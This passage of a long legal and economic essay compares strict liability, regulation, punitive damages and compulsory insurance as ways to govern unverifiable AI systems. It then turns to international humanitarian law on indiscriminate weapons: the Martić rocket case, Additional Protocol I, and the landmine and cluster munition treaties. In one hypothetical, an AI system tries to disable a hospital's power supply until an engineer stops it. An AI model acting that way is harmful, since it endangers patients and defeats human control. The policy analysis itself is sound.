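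The condition could decide an AI case. Many people use AI systems, but only a few companies build the most capable ones, and the public doesn't expose those companies to any comparable danger. The reason behind the condition therefore favours the victims, though a court that defined the activity as broadly as the courts in Boston's sample might still call it common. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil compares developing the most capable systems to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. Other writers have proposed strict liability for states that use autonomous weapons, and the law professor Paul Ohm called for it after the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

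All of these versions still require harm. Section 20, reproduced in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability*, imposes liability for "physical harm resulting from the activity". In *Dyer v. Maine Drilling*, a case in Open Casebook, Maine's highest court adopted the Restatement's rule, so the Dyers did not have to prove that the company had blasted carelessly, but they still had to prove that the blasting had damaged their property.

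### How the rule is meant to affect the decision to release

In a negligence case, the court compares the precautions the defendant took with the ones it should have taken. Simons observes that courts find it very difficult to judge whether the defendant should have engaged in the activity at all. Weil makes the same point about AI in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of a longer article. He explains that under current US law, refraining from building or deploying a system does not count as a reasonable precaution. A developer that takes every reasonable precaution is therefore not negligent, even if it should never have released the system.

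Under strict liability the court does not have to judge that decision. The developer must pay for any harm, so it has a financial reason not to release the system if it expects the payments to exceed the benefit. The economist Steven Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, applied this reasoning to driving. Drivers who must pay for every accident they cause will drive only when a journey is worth more to them than the payments they expect to make.

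Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the condition for when an activity is worthwhile:

g ≥ x + p(x)h

Here g is the gain from the activity, x is the amount spent on care, p(x) is the probability of an accident after spending that amount, and h is the harm an accident would do. The best level of care minimizes x + p(x)h.

Suppose that releasing a system would earn its developer $50 million, and that an accident would do $4 billion of harm. The chance of an accident is 2%, or 1% if the developer spends $20 million on safeguards. The safeguards are worth buying because they reduce the expected harm from $80 million to $40 million. But the safeguards and the remaining expected harm total $60 million, which is more than the release would earn, so it would be better not to release the system.

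The table shows the average result of each choice, first for society and then for developers in different legal and financial positions.

| | Release without safeguards | Release with safeguards | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | −$30m | −$10m | 0 |
| Developer that can pay in full, strict liability | −$30m | −$10m | 0 |
| Developer that can pay in full, negligence | −$30m | +$30m | 0 |
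| Developer with assets of $500m, strict liability | +$40m | +$25m | 0 |

A developer that faces strict liability and can pay damages in full bears the same costs as society, so it does not release the system. Under negligence, the same developer buys the safeguards, owes nothing if an accident happens, and makes $30 million from a release that costs society $10 million on average. Strict liability can therefore influence a decision to deploy even if no harm, and so no lawsuit, ever follows.

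The calculation needs a probability, however, and nobody has a reliable one for an unverifiable system, so the developer will use its own guess. If it puts the chance of an accident at one in 10,000, it expects to pay only $400,000 and goes ahead. Strict liability has an advantage over the endangerment offences because the court does not have to estimate the risk, but how much it deters a developer still depends on the developer's own estimate.

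### Losses larger than the firm

The last row of the table shows a developer that cannot pay for all the harm an accident would cause. The victims would lose $4 billion, but the developer has only $500 million, so it can lose no more than that. It expects to pay $10 million in damages if it releases the system without safeguards and $5 million if it releases it with them. Since the safeguards cost $20 million and save it only $5 million, it releases the system without them, which is the worst choice for society. It would make the same choice if the harm were $400 billion.

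Lawyers call a defendant judgment proof when it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) gives the example of an electricity company with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing losses in the billions. He shows that the company may engage in too much risky activity and take too little care.

He also shows that negligence can produce more care than strict liability when assets are limited, because a careful firm escapes negligence liability altogether. For a developer with $1.5 billion, the safeguards remove a 2% chance of losing everything under negligence, which is worth $30 million, so it buys them. Under strict liability they only halve that chance, which is worth $15 million, so it doesn't. The developer releases the system under either rule.

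Shavell considers several remedies. A legislature can require firms to hold a minimum level of assets, but this also excludes firms that could afford the expected harm but not the worst case. For example, a chemical plant might have a small chance of causing several million dollars of damage, for an expected loss of only $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would stop some operators who would gladly pay the $100,000. Courts can extend liability to a parent company or others who control the firm, which works if they have their own assets at stake. Prison may deter managers when losing the firm's money does not. The last remedy is to regulate safety directly.

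### When rules before release do better

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, published as a journal article in 1984, identifies four considerations that determine whether liability or prior regulation controls a risk better. Regulation has the advantage when:

- the regulator knows at least as much about the risk as the firm does;
- the firm could not pay for all the harm it might cause;
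- the firm might escape a lawsuit even if it did cause harm;
- regulation would not cost much more to administer than lawsuits.

The firm's inability to pay clearly favours regulating systems that could cause a catastrophe. So does its chance of escaping a lawsuit, if the accident destroys the evidence or the courts. For smaller harms, it is less certain that the firm could escape a lawsuit. Weil expects that victims could trace many AI harms to a particular system and company, but this is harder when one company trains a model, another modifies it and a third sells it to the public.

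A company usually understands its own product better than an official does, which is a reason to prefer liability to regulation. That advantage is smaller when a system cannot be verified, because the developer does not know the failure rate either. The developer still knows how it built the system and what went wrong in testing, and a regulator could require it to disclose this. But a regulator that cannot measure the risk may still set the wrong standard, and so permit dangerous systems or block safe ones.

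Liability also tends to be cheaper to administer than regulation, because courts act only after harm, while a regulator has to examine every system, including those that would never have hurt anyone. The difference matters less if regulation applies only to the few companies that build the most capable systems.

A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984), finds that using both is generally better than relying on either alone. Regulation alone may leave too many firms in a dangerous business, because a firm that follows the safety rules does not have to pay for the harm it still causes. Requiring permission for each release can address this directly, since the authority can refuse.

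### Punitive damages for a catastrophe that has not happened

Weil wants AI governance to rely mainly on liability. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he responds to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who would use tort law, the civil law of compensation, mainly to fill gaps until regulation arrives. He thinks tort law's main advantage is that it makes developers bear the cost of the risks they impose on other people.

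Strict liability is hard to apply to the worst accidents because nobody can collect damages afterward. Human extinction would leave no claimants, and a lesser catastrophe could bankrupt the developer and exceed any plausible insurance policy. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes collecting the money earlier, when a system causes a smaller harm related to the catastrophic risk. The court would compensate the victims and add punitive damages that reflect the expected cost of the catastrophe that did not happen.

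Suppose a system has a 1% chance of causing an accident that does $100 million of harm. It also has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of harm, for which nobody could ever collect. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million. To make the developer bear that cost through the smaller accident, which happens only one time in a hundred, the court has to award punitive damages of $10 billion:

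(0.0001 × $1 trillion) ÷ 0.01 = $10 billion

A developer that expects such an award has a reason to consider the catastrophe before it releases the system. But if it can't pay $10 billion, its limited assets again weaken the incentive.

The proposal also depends on smaller accidents being fairly common. If the chance of a smaller accident were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1%, the punitive award would have to be $1 trillion, which no company could pay. If the catastrophe came without a smaller accident first, there would be no award. Weil concedes in a comment under his summary that the framework would not work well if developers expect few such accidents.

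Even a clear warning may not be enough for punitive damages. Suppose a system tries to disable a hospital's power supply and an engineer stops it in time. This would be strong evidence of danger, but nobody has been injured, so nobody can bring the claim on which the punitive damages depend. Weil's near misses must therefore be accidents that injure someone but fall short of catastrophe.

A developer might also respond by preventing the small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil acknowledges this danger. He would tie the award to how much the best precautions against the small accident would also reduce the catastrophic risk, so that a developer would gain less from preventing only the small accidents.

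The court would also need the probability of a catastrophe, which no test can establish for an unverifiable system. If experts disagree about whether it is one in 10,000 or one in a million, the award in the example could be $10 billion or $100 million, and the judge would have to choose a figure.

Current US law does not allow such awards. Punitive damages require malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil found no precedent for calculating them from injuries that did not happen. He believes courts have the power to change both rules but considers legislation more likely.

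### Compulsory insurance

Weil would also require developers to carry liability insurance that increases with the dangerous capabilities of their systems. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), Harvard Law School's notice of a talk he gave that February, lists this requirement alongside strict liability and punitive damages. A developer that could not find a policy it could afford would not be allowed to train or deploy its system. Going ahead without insurance would break the law whether or not harm followed, so the requirement resembles a licence issued by an insurer instead of a public authority.

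Shavell's 2005 paper shows why insurance can help. Someone with assets of $100,000 and a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm expects to pay only $1,000. If the law requires that person to buy $500,000 of cover, the premium is $5,000, closer to the expected harm of $10,000. Careful customers can also get a lower premium, but only if the insurer can observe their care. Otherwise insurance can make people less careful, because the insurer pays for accidents and taking care doesn't lower the premium.

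An insurer can check whether an AI developer has installed a particular safeguard. It can't easily check how much the safeguard reduces the risk of a system that nobody can verify, so it may refuse to cover the system or charge a very high premium. A refusal would stop the release, which suits Weil's purpose, but it might also stop a safe system.

Governments faced this problem with nuclear power. Ha-Chi Tran's *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes how the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor operators to buy a limited amount of private insurance, with a federal guarantee for losses above that amount. Europe's Paris Convention has three layers of compensation: at least €700 million in private insurance, €500 million from national funds and €300 million from member states jointly. The public layers help compensate victims, but they don't make the operator pay for the largest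 accidents. Tran warns that similar backing for AI could leave the public to cover the losses while private companies keep the profits.

### If nobody can predict what the system will do

Tran's main argument is that prevention alone is insufficient, and that lawmakers should pay more attention to compensation and responsibility after harm occurs, without abandoning the rules that apply beforehand. AI systems change as companies retrain them and people use them in new settings, so some harms appear only after deployment. Nobody can list these harms in advance or estimate their probability.

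This is a good reason to have a compensation system, since some accidents will happen under any set of rules, but it is a weaker reason to rely on one for deterrence. A developer that cannot predict an accident cannot include its cost in the decision to release. Tran also notes that private insurance works best for foreseeable and limited losses. A rule that applies before release does not have to predict each failure, because it can forbid release until the developer produces evidence of safety. The strongest objection to such a rule is that it might keep a useful system off the market indefinitely because the evidence cannot exist.

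Tran also questions whether strict liability makes sense if developers cannot prevent the harm. On Shavell's theory it still can, because a developer who has no useful precautions to take can decide not to release the system. Whether withholding the system is desirable depends on how much people would lose without it.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) gives an economic reason to expect companies to release unverified systems. In the paper's model, automating a task gets cheaper quickly as computing improves, but checking the result gets cheaper much more slowly because it depends on human time and expertise. More and more tasks therefore become cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. A company that deploys a system for such a task keeps the profit, while other people bear much of the risk. Competitors that pay for verification are at a disadvantage, so deploying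 without it becomes the rational choice for each company.

They recommend liability that makes companies pay for rare but very large losses. They also warn against using one AI system to check another, because both may miss the same errors, much as the separately written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed together. Their argument is a theoretical model and doesn't measure what companies spend on verification, but it is consistent with the example of the developer that skips its safeguards. Stronger liability would encourage companies to verify more where verification is possible. Where it is impossible, spending more on tests achieves little, and liability matters mainly because it affects whether companies release the system.

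### Bills and directives

In 2025, US Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the *AI LEAD Act*, which would create a federal right to sue over AI systems. The bill would make a developer liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, a broken express warranty, or a defect that makes the system unreasonably dangerous. Liability for a dangerous defect would be strict, so it would apply even if the developer had taken all possible care. All four claims require harm, which the bill defines to include financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress.

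Under the bill, someone who claims a design was defective would usually have to prove that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the foreseeable risk. This could be difficult if every known way of building the system leaves it unverifiable. The claimant wouldn't have to prove this if the design was "manifestly unreasonable", and victims might argue that this describes any system with an unmeasured chance of killing many people.

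Under the bill, if the developer is insolvent or outside the court's reach, the victim may sue the deployer (the company or person that put the system to use) for everything the developer would have owed. That gives businesses a reason to be careful about whose systems they adopt, although a small business may be no better able to pay than the developer. The bill also bars developers from using contract terms to waive people's rights or unreasonably limit their own liability, and the US Attorney General could seek penalties for such terms even if there had been no accident. But releasing a dangerous system that hurts nobody would not break the bill's liability rules.

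The European Union's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853), which member countries must write into national law by 9 December 2026, imposes a narrower strict liability than the rule in *Rylands*. It applies only if a product is defective, and it allows a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect. By contrast, someone injured by blasting need not show that anything was wrong with the dynamite, and Rylands and Horrocks had to pay for a flood through shafts they knew nothing about.

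The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make it easier for victims to prove claims based on fault, but withdrew it in 2025. The directive, too, would have applied only after someone had suffered damage.

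## Rockets on Zagreb: the rule against indiscriminate weapons

Unlike compensation law, international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, prohibits some attacks whether or not they hurt anyone. One of its rules prohibits attacks with indiscriminate weapons, which cannot be aimed at a specific military target or have effects that cannot be limited as the law requires. An international court applied that rule to the rockets that struck Zagreb, Croatia's capital, in May 1995.

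### The attack and the trial

On 1 May 1995 the Croatian army began an offensive in Western Slavonia, then held by the Republic of Serbian Krajina, a breakaway Serb state inside Croatia. Krajina's president, Milan Martić, ordered rocket attacks on Zagreb in response. On 2 May, without warning, Orkan rockets hit streets in the city centre, a school and a village near the airport, killing five people and injuring at least 160. The next day more rockets hit the national theatre and a children's hospital, killing two people and injuring 54. One of the dead was a police officer trying to defuse an unexploded bomblet outside the hospital.

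The International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), a United Nations court in The Hague, convicted Martić in 2007. On appeal, the ICTY (2008) upheld its findings about Zagreb, and the news organisation IWPR reported that his 35-year sentence stood. The sentence also covered crimes connected with the expulsion of Croats and other non-Serbs, so it is unclear how long a sentence he would have received for the rocket attacks alone.

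The Orkan is an unguided rocket, designed mainly for use against soldiers and armoured vehicles. Each one that hit Zagreb carried 288 bomblets, and each bomblet contained 420 metal pellets. The launcher was 47 to 51 kilometres from the city, at the limit of its range. An artillery expert, Jožef Poje, worked out from the rocket's firing tables how far it might stray at 49 kilometres. The answer was an ellipse that extended 972 metres from its centre along one axis and 1,032 metres along the other:

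π × 972 m × 1,032 m ≈ 3.15 million m², or 315 hectares

One rocket's bomblets covered about two hectares, so the area where they might land was more than 150 times as large. Krajina's army reported firing at the defence ministry, the presidential palace and the airport. Of these, it hit only the airport, where one bomblet landed in a car park.

Martić's lawyers cited a much smaller ellipse, 180 metres by 165, from a memorandum by UN military observers. The appeal judges replied that the memorandum did not explain the calculation, and that even this spread would hardly make the trial court's finding unreasonable.

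The trial judges had found that the Orkan could not hit specific targets from that distance, so it made no difference whether Zagreb contained military targets. They inferred from the weapon, and from Martić's knowledge of its effects, that he had wilfully made civilians the object of the attack. The prosecution did not need to produce an order naming civilians as the target.

It did have Martić's own words, however. Months before the attacks, he had told the US ambassador that attacking civilian targets in Zagreb was an option, and afterwards he spoke to a UN envoy of rocket strikes that would kill 100,000 people. The case over the first day would have been weaker against a leader who had said nothing similar. The judges reasoned that by the second day, news coverage had made the rockets' effects plain to everyone.

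Martić also argued that many armies had used similar weapons, but the appeal judges dismissed this as irrelevant. They held that Croatia's failure to evacuate civilians did not excuse him, because one side's failures do not reduce the other's obligations. They also held that it did not matter whether he was acting in self-defence, because the question was how he had carried out the attack.

Finally, he argued that the shelling was a lawful reprisal, an otherwise illegal act that one side commits to make its enemy obey the law. A reprisal has to be a last resort and follow a formal warning. Peace talks were still going on, and Krajina had given no formal warning.

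### The three limbs of Article 51(4)

The rule is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(4) prohibits three kinds of attack.

Limb (a) covers attacks "not directed at a specific military objective", even if the weapon is perfectly accurate. Townley (2017), in *Indiscriminate Attacks and the Past, Present, and Future of the Rules/Standards*, gives the example of a soldier firing an artillery shell blindly.

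Limb (b) covers attacks with a weapon or tactic that "cannot be directed" at a particular military target. Townley's example is a bomb hanging from a balloon, which goes where the wind takes it. Such an attack falls under limb (b) even if the attacker wants to hit a barracks, because the weapon cannot be aimed at one.

Limb (c) covers weapons or tactics whose effects the attacker cannot limit as the Protocol requires. Even an accurately aimed weapon falls under this limb if its effects then spread beyond the attacker's control. A biological weapon, for example, might hit the right barracks and then infect the neighbouring town.

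In all three cases the attack must also be "of a nature to strike" military targets and civilians without distinction. Those words describe what the attack is liable to do, so it need not have struck anyone. Article 51(5) adds two more kinds of indiscriminate attack. One is bombardment that treats several separate military targets in a town as a single target. The other is an attack that "may be expected" to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage. This last test depends on what was foreseeable at the time.

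The rule applies only to attacks, which Article 49 defines as acts of violence against the adversary. A state that builds an unaimable rocket and keeps it in a warehouse has not broken Article 51(4), although Article 36 requires states to review new weapons. The rule therefore applies later than a licensing rule but earlier than compensation law.

### Indiscriminate by nature or by use

A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if every use of it would be unlawful. A lawful weapon becomes indiscriminate by use when someone uses it in the wrong place or in the wrong way, but an army can still keep it and use it lawfully elsewhere.

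Few weapons are indiscriminate by nature, because one can nearly always imagine a lawful use. Townley quotes the test in the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual*, which is whether a weapon's use "is expected to be illegal in all circumstances". Almost any weapon passes if the target is a desert barracks with no civilians nearby. An army can use incendiary weapons where the fire won't spread out of control. Townley argues that even simple landmines can pass if an army marks the minefield and uses it as a barrier against an advancing enemy.

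The Orkan would pass too, since an army could fire it from closer range at tanks in open country. The trial judges called it "an indiscriminate weapon", but they based that finding on the distance it was fired from that day as well as its design. The appeal judges upheld the finding only "in the circumstances of the case". *Martić* is therefore better authority on using an inaccurate weapon against a city than on weapons that are unlawful however they are used.

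The International Court of Justice, which settles disputes between states and advises UN bodies, faced the harder question in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. It held that states must never use weapons that cannot distinguish between civilian and military targets. Britain had argued that a small nuclear weapon might kill few civilians if a state used it against warships on the high seas or troops in a sparsely populated area. Like the desert barracks in the earlier example, these targets have few civilians nearby.

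The court answered that no state defending such uses had specified the circumstances that would justify them, or shown that a limited nuclear strike would not escalate. It found the use of nuclear weapons "scarcely reconcilable" with the law of armed conflict, but said it did not have enough information to conclude that every use would be illegal. It held, by seven votes to seven with the president's casting vote, that their use would generally be unlawful, but left open the extreme case of a state defending its own survival. The court declined to prohibit every use partly because it lacked information, whereas a licensing authority lacking the same information would have refused permission.

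States can avoid the difficulty of applying the general rule against indiscriminate weapons by banning a particular weapon by treaty, as many have done with anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions. Townley worries that such bans may cover weapons with wholly appropriate uses, and expects more bans if the general rule remains hard to apply. Outsiders rarely see the records that would show what an attacker was aiming at, so they tend to judge an attack by the damage.

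The case of Ante Gotovina, a Croatian general, shows how difficult it is to infer from damage that an attack was unlawful. ICTY trial judges examined his army's shelling of four towns in 1995 and treated every shell that landed more than 200 metres from a lawful target as evidence of an unlawful attack. By that measure, Townley reports, 4.5% of the attacks were unlawful, and the judges inferred criminal intent. In 2012 the appeal judges unanimously rejected the 200-metre standard because the trial judges had not based it on any evidence, and a majority acquitted him.

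International humanitarian law (IHL) contains no figure for how accurate a weapon must be. An error of a kilometre in a capital city is clearly too much, but lawyers have to argue about smaller errors case by case. Without an agreed limit to test a weapon against, it is difficult to call it unverifiable in the strict sense.

### Precautions before an attack

Article 57 of the Protocol regulates how people decide to attack. Those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons and methods to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must not launch an attack if they expect excessive civilian harm, and the attack must be cancelled or suspended if this becomes apparent later. They must also give effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not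 permit it.

At Martić's appeal, his lawyers said that Krajina's only alternative to the Orkan was the Luna, a more powerful rocket. Prosecutors replied that the Luna would have been the more logical choice against military targets. The judges thought the Luna irrelevant to whether the Orkan was indiscriminate. Alternatives do matter under Article 57, however, because an attacker with two suitable weapons must take all feasible care to choose the one that endangers fewer civilians. A lack of alternatives does not excuse firing the Orkan, since the attacker can also decide not to attack.

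As in negligence, the standard is what a careful planner would have done, but a planner can breach this duty without hurting anyone. Firing at an unchecked building is a breach even if the building turns out to be an empty barracks. The duty requires only "feasible" checks, so a commander who made every practicable check and was still mistaken about the target has complied. This limit helps an attacker who faces uncertainty that no check could have removed, but the separate ban on unaimable weapons still applies.

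### Whether the attack must hurt anyone

On 3 May, some of the rockets landed in the suburbs of Novi Zagreb, Čehi and Žitnjak and did no damage. If none of the rockets on either day had done any damage, Martić's order and his knowledge would have been the same, but his criminal responsibility would have depended on which court tried him.

| Rule | Who is responsible | Must someone die or be seriously hurt? | State of mind |
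|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol I, Article 51(4) | The state or other party to the conflict | No | None specified |
| Protocol I, Article 85(3)(b) | An individual | Yes | Wilful, and knowing that the attack will cause excessive civilian harm |
| ICTY crime of attacks on civilians | An individual | Yes | Wilful |
| Rome Statute, Article 8(2)(b)(i) | An individual | No | Intending to attack civilians |
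| Rome Statute, Article 8(2)(b)(iv) | An individual | No | Knowing that the attack will cause clearly excessive harm |

Article 85(3) lists "grave breaches" of the Protocol, which count as war crimes. One is launching an indiscriminate attack knowing that it will cause excessive civilian harm. The paragraph's opening words limit the list to acts "causing death or serious injury to body or health". Firing indiscriminate rockets that land harmlessly still violates Article 51(4), but it is not this grave breach. The Protocol requires states to "repress" grave breaches, which in practice means prosecuting them, but only to "suppress" lesser ones.

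The ICTY took the same approach in the case of Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. Its 2003 trial judgment defined the crime of attacking civilians as acts of violence that cause death or serious injury among them, and held that "wilfully" includes recklessness. *Martić* kept the requirement of death or serious injury. Terrorising civilians is a separate crime, for which the attacker's primary purpose must be to spread terror. According to IWPR's *Serb General Milosevic Appeals*, prosecutors in a later case read the *Galić* appeal judgment as not requiring death or serious injury for that crime.

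The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), dropped the requirement of a harmful result. Article 8(2)(b)(i) makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. In the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader convicted in 2014, the ICC held that the equivalent crime in a civil war does not require a harmful result either. The judges also accepted that an indiscriminate attack can amount to an attack on civilians, depending on the attacker's intention.

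The crime of disproportionate attack in Article 8(2)(b)(iv) is "intentionally launching an attack" in the knowledge that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. The crime is complete at the launch, so a general who fires a missile at a crowded market to kill one soldier has committed it even if the warhead fails to explode.

Article 8(2)(b)(xx), which covers the use of "inherently indiscriminate" weapons, seems the closest provision to the Orkan. But it applies only to weapons that are already comprehensively prohibited and listed in an annex to the Statute. The member states have never adopted an annex, so no one can be convicted under (xx), however indiscriminate the weapon. When the states added biological weapons, blinding lasers and weapons that injure with fragments invisible to X-rays in 2017, they gave each its own paragraph.

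The ICC can thus punish an attack that hurts nobody, but it requires the accused to have been more certain of the consequences than the ICTY did. Under Article 30 of the Statute, a person knows of a consequence only if aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The Case Matrix Network, which publishes digests of international criminal law, says that recklessness may not be enough for the Statute's crime of attacking protected buildings. At the ICTY, someone who ordered an attack needed only to be aware of a "substantial likelihood" that a crime would follow, though the judges added that awareness of some risk, "however low", was not enough.

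Suppose a commander uses a weapon with a one-in-a-million chance of killing ten thousand civilians, and nobody dies. Under the ICTY's approach, this is not a crime because there were no deaths. The ICC's approach doesn't require deaths, but it does require the commander to have known that they would occur, and this commander did not. Neither court could convict, though an American prosecutor might argue that the same act was reckless endangerment.

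### The state's breach and the commander's crime

The state is easier to hold responsible in principle. Article 91 of the Protocol makes a party to a conflict responsible for everything its armed forces do, so nobody has to identify a guilty officer. The general law of state responsibility requires damage or fault only if the particular rule does, and Article 51(4) contains neither requirement. A state therefore breaks the law if its army fires a rocket it cannot aim at a city, even if the rocket does no damage.

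The consequences may be slight, however. Article 91 requires compensation only "if the case demands", and little would be due for an attack that hit only a pond. The other side can call on the state to stop and to promise not to do it again, but it can go to an international court only if that court has jurisdiction, which usually depends on the states' consent. The Protocol also created a fact-finding commission, but it can investigate only grave breaches and other serious violations. The rule is therefore one of the hardest to enforce when no harm has occurred, even though it is the one that most clearly does not require harm.

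A prosecutor who wants to convict a commander has to prove what he knew. For Martić, the judges relied on his office, his involvement with Krajina's weapons and his own threats. They rejected his claim that he lacked the military knowledge to understand the Orkan. Prosecutors also charged him, in the alternative, with failing to prevent the attack or punish those who carried it out, according to an early decision reproduced in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Article 86 of the Protocol makes superiors responsible for a subordinate's breach if they had information that should have enabled them to foresee it and did not do everything feasible to stop it. A commander who leaves the reports unread can therefore still be responsible, but only if a subordinate committed a breach.

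All of this was easier to prove because the Orkan was well understood. Anyone who consulted its firing tables could have seen how inaccurate it was and predicted what would happen in Zagreb. If Krajina had fired an untested rocket, Poje would have had no tables to work from. Prosecutors would have had to show from the craters that the rocket could not be aimed, and a few harmless craters in a suburb would have proved very little.

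The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) treats as prohibited any weapon that users cannot "reliably" direct at a military target, which would cover some untested weapons. The word "reliably" does not appear in the Protocol. Under the ICRC's wording, a state that cannot tell where its rocket will land has a legal problem before it fires. Under a narrower reading, the rocket is unlawful only if it in fact cannot be aimed, and this is harder to prove when the state does not know where it will land.

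## Landmines and cluster munitions: banning weapons whose effects cannot be limited

A commander who fires an inaccurate rocket such as the Orkan still chooses when to fire it and roughly where it will go, but a soldier who lays a landmine chooses only the place. An enemy soldier may set off the mine the next morning, or a farmer may do so thirty years later. *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), a treaty on mines and booby-traps, defines a mine as a munition designed to explode when a person or vehicle touches it, comes near it or is present.

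Compensation law works badly for landmines. By the time a mine injures a farmer, the soldier who laid it may be dead, the army may no longer exist, and nobody may know who was responsible. Testing doesn't solve the problem either, because a farmer can set off a perfectly working mine just as a soldier can. Engineers can test how long a mine stays dangerous, but they can't test who will walk past it during that time.

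The 1996 Protocol limits how long certain mines may stay active and regulates where armies put them. Anti-personnel mines explode when a person touches or comes near them, and the Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans them however short their working life.

### Ten thousand mines under the 1996 limits

The Protocol came into force in December 1998, and the United Nations' membership record, *Protocol II, as amended on 3 May 1996*, lists 107 parties. The Protocol makes each side in a conflict responsible for all the mines it uses. An army must record where it lays them, take feasible precautions to protect civilians, and clear or maintain the minefields after the fighting. It must not place mines away from any military objective, deliver them by a method that it cannot direct at a military objective, or lay them where it expects excessive civilian harm. The Protocol calls any such placement indiscriminate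 use, so an army breaches it by placing the mine, even if no one ever comes near it.

An army that lays anti-personnel mines by hand can keep civilians out by fencing, marking and guarding the area. It must then clear the mines before it leaves, unless another state's forces take over the job. An army that scatters mines from aircraft or artillery usually can't fence the area, so the Protocol limits the mines themselves. They must be designed so that no more than 10% fail to self-destruct within 30 days. They must also have a backup that disables them, such as a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days. The same limits apply to mines laid by hand outside a fenced area, with a temporary exception for some that fire in one direction.

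Suppose an aircraft drops 10,000 mines that only just meet both limits:

10,000 × 0.10 = 1,000 mines that have not destroyed themselves after 30 days

10,000 × 0.001 = 10 mines that still work after 120 days

The backup therefore has to disable at least 990 of the 1,000 mines that failed to self-destruct. A villager who comes home after four months may find a thousand mines, ten of them live, and probably can't tell which ten. During the first 30 days, all 10,000 could be live. The limits shorten the time that mines are dangerous, but they don't control who sets one off during that time.

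Testers can check these limits. They can test about 3,000 mines at once, and if all of them stop working within 120 days, the testers can show by the rule of three that the design meets the stricter limit. But the limits cover only "activated" mines, so a mine that never armed itself doesn't count, though it still contains explosive. They also apply to how a manufacturer designs and builds the mine. If 2,000 of the 10,000 survive an unusually cold month, the state can reply that it designed them properly and blame the cold.

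The Protocol is less strict about scattered anti-vehicle mines, which need a self-destruct or self-neutralising mechanism only "to the extent feasible". States could also delay applying the limits to their older mines for up to nine years.

### A ban that ignores reliability

Many governments thought the Protocol too weak. *Breaking New Ground* (Docherty, 2009) describes how a group led by Canada left the forum that had negotiated the Protocol, which required consensus for every decision, and worked with campaigners on a separate treaty. Members of the resulting Ottawa Convention promise never to use, develop, produce, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must also destroy their existing mines, apart from a small number for training in mine clearance.

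The ban covers mines designed to be set off by a person's presence, proximity or contact. It applies even if the mine reliably destroys itself after four hours or lies in the middle of a guarded field. A similar device that a soldier fires by remote control is legal because the soldier can see who is there. Anti-vehicle mines are also outside the ban. Canada's act implementing the convention covers mines "designed, altered or intended" to explode in this way, so a manufacturer's description of the product does not settle whether it is banned.

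The two treaties also differ in whom their members must punish.

| | 1996 Protocol | Ottawa Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-personnel mine that meets the reliability limits | Legal, with precautions | Banned |
| Keeping a stockpile | Legal | Banned, except for training |
| Conduct that states must punish as a crime | Breaking the rules and wilfully killing or seriously injuring civilians | Any activity that the convention prohibits |
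| Must someone be hurt? | Yes | No |

Article 14 of the Protocol requires states to prevent and suppress every violation, but it requires criminal penalties only for people who "wilfully kill or cause serious injury to civilians". If a pilot scatters 10,000 mines with no self-destruct mechanism around a village, and a clearance team removes them all before anyone steps on one, the pilot's state has broken the Protocol, but Article 14 doesn't oblige it to prosecute the pilot. Even if a mine killed someone, the state wouldn't have to prosecute a pilot who had only been careless.

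Article 9 of the Ottawa Convention requires states to impose penal sanctions to prevent and suppress "any activity prohibited to a State Party". That covers both the pilot and a company director who keeps one crate of mines in a warehouse. Britain's Landmines Act 1998 sets a maximum of fourteen years in prison, and the prosecutor doesn't have to show that the mines hurt or endangered anyone. The reckless endangerment cases depended on how likely an injury was. Courts don't have to consider that under the Ottawa Convention, because the states settled it for the whole category of weapon when they agreed the ban.

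The drawback is that the ban also covers mines that would never have hurt a civilian, such as those in a well-guarded strip along a border. A state that accepts the convention has decided that it cannot reliably separate these uses from those that endanger civilians, or that trying to isn't worth the risk.

### The M85 in Norway and in Lebanon

Cluster munitions are shells, rockets or bombs that open in the air and scatter smaller explosives, called submunitions or bomblets, over a wide area. Docherty points out that a mine that kills a farmer after the war has worked as its designers intended. A bomblet that kills a farmer later is a dud, because it should have exploded when it landed. If engineers could make duds rare enough, they could remove most of the danger after a war, but not the danger to civilians in the area during the attack.

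Several governments believed that engineers had already done this. Their best example was the M85, a 292-gram bomblet from Israel Military Industries with a backup fuse meant to destroy it within seconds if it fails to explode on landing. Britain fired 102,802 of them in Iraq in 2003, and its commanders assumed a failure rate of 0.74%. Some states wanted the planned treaty on cluster munitions to allow any type with either such a fuse or a failure rate below 1%.

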